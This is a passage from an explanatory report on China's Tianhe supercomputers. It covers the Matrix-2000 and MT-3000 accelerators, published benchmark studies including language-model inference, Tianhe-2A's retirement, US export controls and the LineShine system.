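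NUDT supported two standard ways of programming accelerators, OpenMP 4.5 and OpenCL 1.2. With OpenMP, programmers keep their existing code and add instructions for the compiler that mark which loops to run in parallel and which to send to the accelerator. OpenCL requires more rewriting, because programmers must put the heavy calculation into separate functions, called kernels, and write a host program that sends kernels and data to the accelerator. In return, the same kernels can run on many makes of chip, though not necessarily fast.

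The small version of Linux on each chip manages its cores. For an OpenCL program, a compiler on the Xeon host translates the kernel into Matrix-2000 instructions. The host then sends the compiled kernel and the data to the accelerator over PCI Express. A program that runs continuously on the accelerator picks up the request, wakes as many threads as it needs from a pool of 32, and divides the work among them. When they finish, the host copies back the results.

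The OpenCL system, MOCL, was based on code from the open-source project POCL and on LLVM, a widely used set of free compiler tools, according to a note for POCL by Fang (2018), one of MOCL's developers at NUDT. Anyone can download this software, and the export controls had not cut NUDT off from it. The team rewrote the part that schedules work on the chip and all the functions that a host program calls. Fang thanked POCL developers at universities in Finland and Britain for "hands-on help".

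### What the MOCL study measured

Zhang and colleagues tested MOCL on 70 small benchmark programs from five public collections. They treated each 32-core supernode as a separate device, so a node with two chips appeared to a program as eight accelerators. On average, the programs ran 7.1 times as fast with 32 threads as with one.

The average speedup of 7.1 depends as much on the choice of benchmarks as on the chip, because results varied widely between programs. EP ran 31.7 times as fast with 32 threads as with one, close to the ideal of 32. It has 4,096 independent groups of tasks, and its kernel runs for 11 seconds at a time, so all the cores stay busy. Some programs were slower with 32 threads than with one. They start a kernel more than 1,400 times for only about 100 microseconds of work each time, so managing the threads takes longer than the calculation. Others have only one or two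 groups of tasks, which leaves most of the 32 cores idle.

The more useful results concern code written for GPUs. GPUs have a small, fast on-chip memory, which OpenCL calls local memory, and programmers copy data into it before using it. The Matrix-2000 has no such memory, so MOCL has to set aside part of the ordinary memory instead, and the copying wastes time. Zhang and colleagues rewrote four programs without the copying, which made them 1.3 times as fast on average and 2.4 times as fast at best.

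The order in which a program reads memory made a much larger difference. On a GPU, neighbouring tasks run at the same time, so they should read neighbouring numbers. MOCL gives a group of tasks to one core, which works through them in turn, so each task should read its own unbroken stretch of memory. In a matrix multiplication program, giving each task its own stretch was 17.7 times as fast as the GPU arrangement. A program well tuned for a GPU could therefore compile and run correctly on Tianhe-2A but reach only a small fraction of the chip's potential speed.

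Zhang and colleagues also ran Clover, a small program that simulates compressible gas flow, on several nodes. They describe a test on 256 nodes and conclude that MOCL scales well, but their plotted results for a problem of fixed size cover only one to four nodes. They report that the running time hardly changed beyond eight processes, the number of supernodes in one node. They had better results when they enlarged the problem along with the number of processes, as the running time rose only slowly.

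### Neutron transport on a million cores

Li and colleagues adapted a larger program, Sweep3D, which calculates how neutrons spread through a material. Sweep3D is a public benchmark from the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, the US Department of Energy's programme for simulating nuclear weapons without test explosions. Its use here isn't evidence that Tianhe-2 was used for weapons work, as the US government suspected. Reactor designers and radiotherapy planners need the same kind of calculation, and the benchmark uses a simplified problem with constant material properties.

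The program divides space into a grid and follows neutrons in a fixed set of directions. It can calculate a cell only after calculating its three upstream neighbours. The work therefore starts in one corner and spreads diagonally through the grid, so most cores are idle at the beginning.

Li and colleagues moved all the main calculation to the accelerators and left the Xeons to pass messages. This required two programs, one for each type of chip, connected by NUDT's own communication libraries. The libraries worked only with C and C++, so the team had to combine the original Fortran code with C.

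On the largest grid, a supernode's 32 cores ran the calculation 13.0 times as fast as one core, or 11.2 times with an extra step that corrects negative neutron counts. On the smallest grid, they ran it only about 4.7 times as fast. Li and colleagues used that smallest grid size for each supernode in their large-scale test, so the cores were already running inefficiently before the number of nodes increased.

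The first run used 640 nodes and took 61 seconds. Later runs increased the total problem size in proportion to the number of nodes, so with perfect scaling the running time would have stayed the same. It rose to 85 seconds on 2,048 nodes and 117 seconds on 3,840, which have just over a million cores and make up about a fifth of the machine. Efficiency relative to the first run fell to 72% and then 52%.

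Part of the loss comes from the method, because the diagonal wave has farther to travel in a larger grid. Li and colleagues also blame communication, writing that supernodes can't exchange data directly, so every message must go up to a Xeon, across to another process and back down. Perhaps NUDT's libraries gave application programmers no way to use the chip's direct links between supernodes. Access to those links would have helped only with messages inside a chip.

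Neither study compares the Matrix-2000 with any other chip. A single Matrix-2000 core is slow, so a program that runs 13 times as fast on 32 cores as on one may still be slower than on the Xeon Phi, or even on the Xeons in the same node. Both teams had the experience to make the comparison. Fang, a co-author of the MOCL paper, had led the 2014 study *Test-driving Intel Xeon Phi*, and Jie Liu, a co-author of the Sweep3D paper, had helped adapt that program to Intel's chip in 2015. Linpack therefore remains the only published benchmark for comparing the machine's performance before and after the upgrade.

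## After Tianhe-2A: successor chips and the argument over export controls

### From the Matrix-2000+ to the MT-3000

NUDT kept the Matrix name for the chips in its next large machine, Tianhe-3. A prototype finished in 2018 used a revised version, the Matrix-2000+, alongside ARM processors from Phytium. The full machine uses the MT-3000, a very different design that puts 16 general-purpose cores on the same chip as the accelerator. These cores run Linux and assign work to the accelerator, as the Xeons did in Tianhe-2A, so NUDT no longer needs Intel host processors.

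The rest of the chip is the kind of DSP that Lu described in Frankfurt. According to *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models*, it has four clusters of 24 arrays each. An array has one control core, which reads a single stream of instructions, and 16 accelerator cores, which all carry out each instruction at once on their own data. Every accelerator core can start three multiply-and-adds per cycle, or six operations, and this accounts for nearly all of the chip's peak:

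4 clusters × 24 arrays × 16 cores × 6 operations per cycle × 1.2 GHz = 11.06 teraflops.

NUDT gives a total of 11.6 teraflops, and the other cores presumably supply the difference. This total is 4.7 times the Matrix-2000's peak. The claimed efficiency of 45.4 gigaflops per watt implies a power draw of about 255 watts, only slightly more than the older chip's 240. Such a large gain in efficiency almost certainly required a newer manufacturing process as well as a more efficient design, so whether a Chinese factory made the chip matters more here than for the Matrix-2000.

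The MT-3000's memory bandwidth is barely higher than the Matrix-2000's. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* puts it at about 120 gigabytes per second in practice, compared with the 96 that Matsuoka reported for the Matrix-2000. To stay busy, the MT-3000 has to perform almost 100 operations on each byte it fetches, about four times as many as its predecessor. The simple array loop that would reach 0.3% of peak on the Matrix-2000 would stay below 0.1% on the MT-3000.

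NUDT responded by adding a lot of fast memory to the chip and leaving programmers to manage it. An accelerator core can access only its own cluster's memory, and the general-purpose cores have to move data between clusters. NUDT also dropped the Matrix-2000's Linux-based software after one generation. The new accelerator has no operating system, so NUDT's programmers had to write their own code to start threads and handle interrupts. They also built a new compiler and maths library, and a new version of their OpenCL system so that older programs could still run.

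### Tianhe-3

*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tianhe-3 as having more than 110,000 nodes, each with one MT-3000, and a peak of 1.6 exaflops (1,600 petaflops). But at the paper's figure of 11.5 teraflops per chip, 110,000 chips would provide about 1.27 exaflops, and 1.6 exaflops would require roughly 139,000 chips. Perhaps "more than 110,000" is a very loose description, or one of the numbers is out of date.

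They used the machine to simulate how the steel of a reactor vessel becomes brittle. A problem of fixed size ran 29.4 times as fast on 8,192 nodes as on 256, 92% of the ideal speedup. Sweep3D's efficiency on Tianhe-2A had dropped to 52%, but the two results aren't comparable, because the steel simulation divides the material into blocks that never exchange data. The test also used at most 7% of the nodes.

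NUDT has not entered Tianhe-3 in the TOP500, but its score can be roughly estimated from a small prototype with MT-3000 chips, which reached 80% of its 12-petaflop peak on Linpack. At the same efficiency, the full machine would score between 1.0 and 1.3 exaflops, enough for about fourth or fifth place on the November 2026 list. Efficiency often falls as machines grow, so the true figure could easily be lower.

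NUDT still competes in the Green Graph500, which ranks machines by how many links of a large network they can follow per watt. TEDA's *Tianhe Supercomputer Tops World Ranking Again* (2025), a notice from Tianjin's development zone, reports a twelfth first place for the "new-generation Tianhe". Following links takes very little arithmetic, so the result suggests that the hardware can do more than run Linpack. But a ranking per watt does not measure a machine's total speed.

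Sources disagree about where Tianhe-3 is. TEDA names the Tianjin centre as NUDT's partner, and NUDT's *Tianhe supercomputer tops GreenGraph 500 Big Data and Small Data ranking* (2024) places the winning systems in Tianjin and Changsha. Glenn K. Lockwood, who keeps an online reference on supercomputers, treats Tianhe-3 as another name for Tianhe Xingyi, a machine in Guangzhou. Tianjin seems more likely, and Lockwood may have mistaken two machines with related hardware for one.

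### Language models on the MT-3000

The MT-3000 supports 16-bit arithmetic, which most language models use and the Matrix-2000 lacked. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference* describes how a team at Beihang University in Beijing used it to run Meta's Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Memory bandwidth was the main obstacle. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the model's parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. One MT-3000 reads 120 gigabytes per second, so it would take about 0.12 seconds to read the model and could give a single user eight or nine tokens per second at best. Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, reads 900 gigabytes per second and could produce about 64 tokens per second. Serving many users at once raises the total output, because they can share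 each reading of the parameters.

The Beihang team merged steps of the calculation so that data stayed on the chip longer, and wrote the most important routines by hand in assembly language. Those routines reached up to 70% of a cluster's peak performance. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the system processed 62–73% more text than two V100-class cards and 67–84% more than an A800, the version of Nvidia's A100 made for the Chinese market.

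The Beihang comparison matched the systems by peak performance, not chip for chip, so it doesn't show that one MT-3000 can replace one A800. It is good evidence that careful programming lets language models use the MT-3000's computing power, though the team only ran already trained models and did not train any. The team also writes that the machine's applications are still largely scientific, such as molecular dynamics, and that deep learning makes poor use of the hardware. Tianhe-3 is probably a fallback for AI work, for people who have access to it and can't get enough GPUs.

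### What happened to Tianhe-2A

Tianhe-2A stayed in fourth place through 2019 and in the top ten until June 2023. TOP500's page for the Guangzhou centre last lists it in June 2025, in 31st place, so it had left the ranking by that November. Its score of 61.44 petaflops was still high enough to qualify. It would have ranked 46th in June 2026, when Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the ranking, listed 63.46 petaflops for 45th place and 55.81 for 46th.

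Tianhe-2A was in 31st place, far from the bottom of the list, so somebody must have taken it off, most likely because it had shut down. Neither the centre nor TOP500 appears to have announced a retirement. China's reluctance to take part doesn't explain the removal very well. The Next Platform wrote in November 2025 that the Chinese national laboratories boycott the list, but a laboratory can do that by submitting nothing new, and its old entries normally stay until faster machines push them off the bottom. Many Chinese machines probably left in that way. TOP500 counted 46 Chinese machines in June 2025, down from 63, and Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported 18 by November 2026.

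Xinhua's *China rolls out new-generation supercomputer* (2023) reported the launch of Tianhe Xingyi, the centre's successor to Tianhe-2A, in December of that year. Xinhua's Chinese-language report still called Tianhe-2 the centre's working machine then, so the two must have overlapped. Lockwood mentions an upgrade to Xingyi in 2025, the year Tianhe-2A dropped off the list.

It is hard to say how much faster Xingyi is, because the centre published no benchmark. Data Center Dynamics reported that it doubles Tianhe-2's performance, but the doubling claimed in the Chinese report covers only general-purpose CPU computing, networking, storage and application services. Tianhe-2A's Xeons supplied about 7.5 of its 100 petaflops, so doubling the CPU part alone would add only about 7.5 petaflops.

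Tianhe-2A's power consumption alone would have been a good reason to switch it off. El Dorado, an American system ranked 41st in June 2026, reached 68 petaflops using 1.1 megawatts, while Tianhe-2A needed 18.5 megawatts for slightly less. Even so, if Tianhe-2A ran until 2025, its Matrix-2000s were in service for seven or eight years, a respectable life for first-generation chips with no other customers.

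### US rules after 2015

On paper, the 2015 listing covered American chip-design software as well as Intel's products, but it left two routes largely open. Chinese chip companies that were not on the list could still buy American tools. And if NUDT or a partner designed a chip and had it made somewhere like Taiwan, the finished chip was generally outside US jurisdiction, even if the factory used American equipment.

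The Commerce Department began with the companies it had not yet listed. In June 2019 it added several more Chinese supercomputer and chip companies to the Entity List and revised NUDT's entry to include more names and addresses. In April 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) added four national supercomputing centres, in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, including Phytium.

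The committee also set a stricter policy, with a presumption of denial for all seven instead of the case-by-case review it had set for NUDT in 2015. It gave broader reasons, citing support for China's "military actors" and military modernisation as well as weapons of mass destruction. It published no more evidence than it had in 2015.

In October 2022, the department introduced rules requiring factories outside the United States to get a licence before supplying many kinds of chips made with American technology to 28 Chinese organisations already on the list, including NUDT. A separate provision covered chips for any supercomputer in China with a peak of at least 100 petaflops in a limited space, whoever owned it. Tianhe-2A's listed peak of 100.68 petaflops is just above that threshold.

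These rules would have made little difference to the Matrix-2000 if NUDT made the chip in China, as it said. A Chinese factory working for a military university is unlikely to apply for a US licence. Washington can restrict such a factory by cutting off its supply of new equipment, which the 2022 rules also did for the most advanced plants. If the chip came from abroad, the foreign-factory rule would have blocked that supply.

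### Whether the refusal backfired

Dongarra and Simon had both expected the refusal to speed up Chinese chip design. Dongarra later called NUDT's replacement of the Xeon Phi in about two years "impressive". The Matrix-2000 partly supports their prediction, since NUDT seems to have begun designing it only after the refusal.

The refusal also guaranteed NUDT's chip a customer, which new chips usually lack. If Intel had delivered, the Guangzhou machine would not have needed NUDT's 35,584 accelerators, and NUDT's engineers would have had much less practice in getting a large accelerator made and keeping tens of thousands of them running. Some of that experience must have helped with the MT-3000.

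The opposing case has had fewer prominent advocates, but considerable evidence supports it. China was already replacing American processors that it could still buy. Sunway TaihuLight, built entirely around a Chinese processor, took first place in the TOP500 ranking in June 2016, less than two years after Intel stopped its shipments to Tianhe-2. Designing such a processor and building the machine takes longer than that, so the work almost certainly began before the refusal. The US did not add the Wuxi centre, which houses TaihuLight, to its Entity List until 2021.

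NUDT's own chips are further evidence of this. The 2017 Matrix-2000 is the chip most clearly due to the refusal, and NUDT used it in only one listed machine. For the MT-3000, NUDT returned to the DSP design, which it had been developing for over a decade before Intel's shipments stopped. The refusal may have sped up the MT-3000's development by giving NUDT more money or urgency, but there is no good evidence of how much.

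The delay also counts against the backfire argument. The refusal probably held up the upgrade by one and a half to two years, allowing for Knights Landing not being on general sale until 2016. It did not reduce the capacity that was eventually added.

Critics of the backfire argument can also note that the upgraded machine still used Intel Xeons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because replacing working host processors would have been wasteful. But the refusal of export licences would have done more damage if it had come before Intel delivered the Xeons.

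### LineShine

Recent discussion of China's replacement of foreign chips has centred on LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that took first place on the TOP500 in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. TOP500 (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores in 304-core LX2 processors, or 45,360 processors. Each has a peak of about 60 teraflops, nearly 25 times that of a Matrix-2000. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* notes that LineShine has no GPUs or other accelerators.

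LineShine also leads the HPCG ranking, where Tianhe-2A was probably weak. It reaches 22.0 petaflops, compared with 17.4 for El Capitan, the American machine in second place on both lists. On Linpack, LineShine delivers 52 gigaflops per watt and El Capitan 61, so Chinese designers are a little behind on efficiency.

LineShine matters to the argument over export controls because its builder produced the fastest machine on the list despite five years under a presumption of denial. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) credits the design and construction to the Shenzhen supercomputing centre and the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, with partners. Both names are in the April 2021 rule, which gives the second as an alias of the first.

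That is strong evidence that a well-funded Chinese group can now build a supercomputer without American processors. It is much weaker evidence that the controls caused this, since China had wanted its own processors long before 2021. It is also little evidence of how good the Matrix-2000 was, because LineShine's processors don't belong to the Matrix line. The clearest connection between the two is Lu Yutong, who presented the Matrix2000 design in Frankfurt. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) names her as LineShine's chief designer.

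Chinese state media go further. *China's LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*, a Global Times article by Ma (2026), calls the machine "fully domestically developed". As with the Matrix-2000, a domestic design may still depend on foreign equipment or a foreign factory. First place on Linpack also does not mean a lead in AI. LineShine came fourth on the mixed-precision benchmark, which allows the lower-precision arithmetic that AI chips are built for. Experts cited by The Express Tribune (2026) thought its ranking might reflect Beijing's wish to show self-sufficiency more than China's place in the AI race.

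No Chinese machine had led the list since TaihuLight in 2017, which supporters of the controls might cite in their favor. But TechSpot (2026) reports that Beijing stopped submitting its most capable systems in 2023, so for at least part of that time the list is a poor guide to what China had built. If the estimate for Tianhe-3 is roughly right, the list omitted one of the world's five or so fastest known machines.
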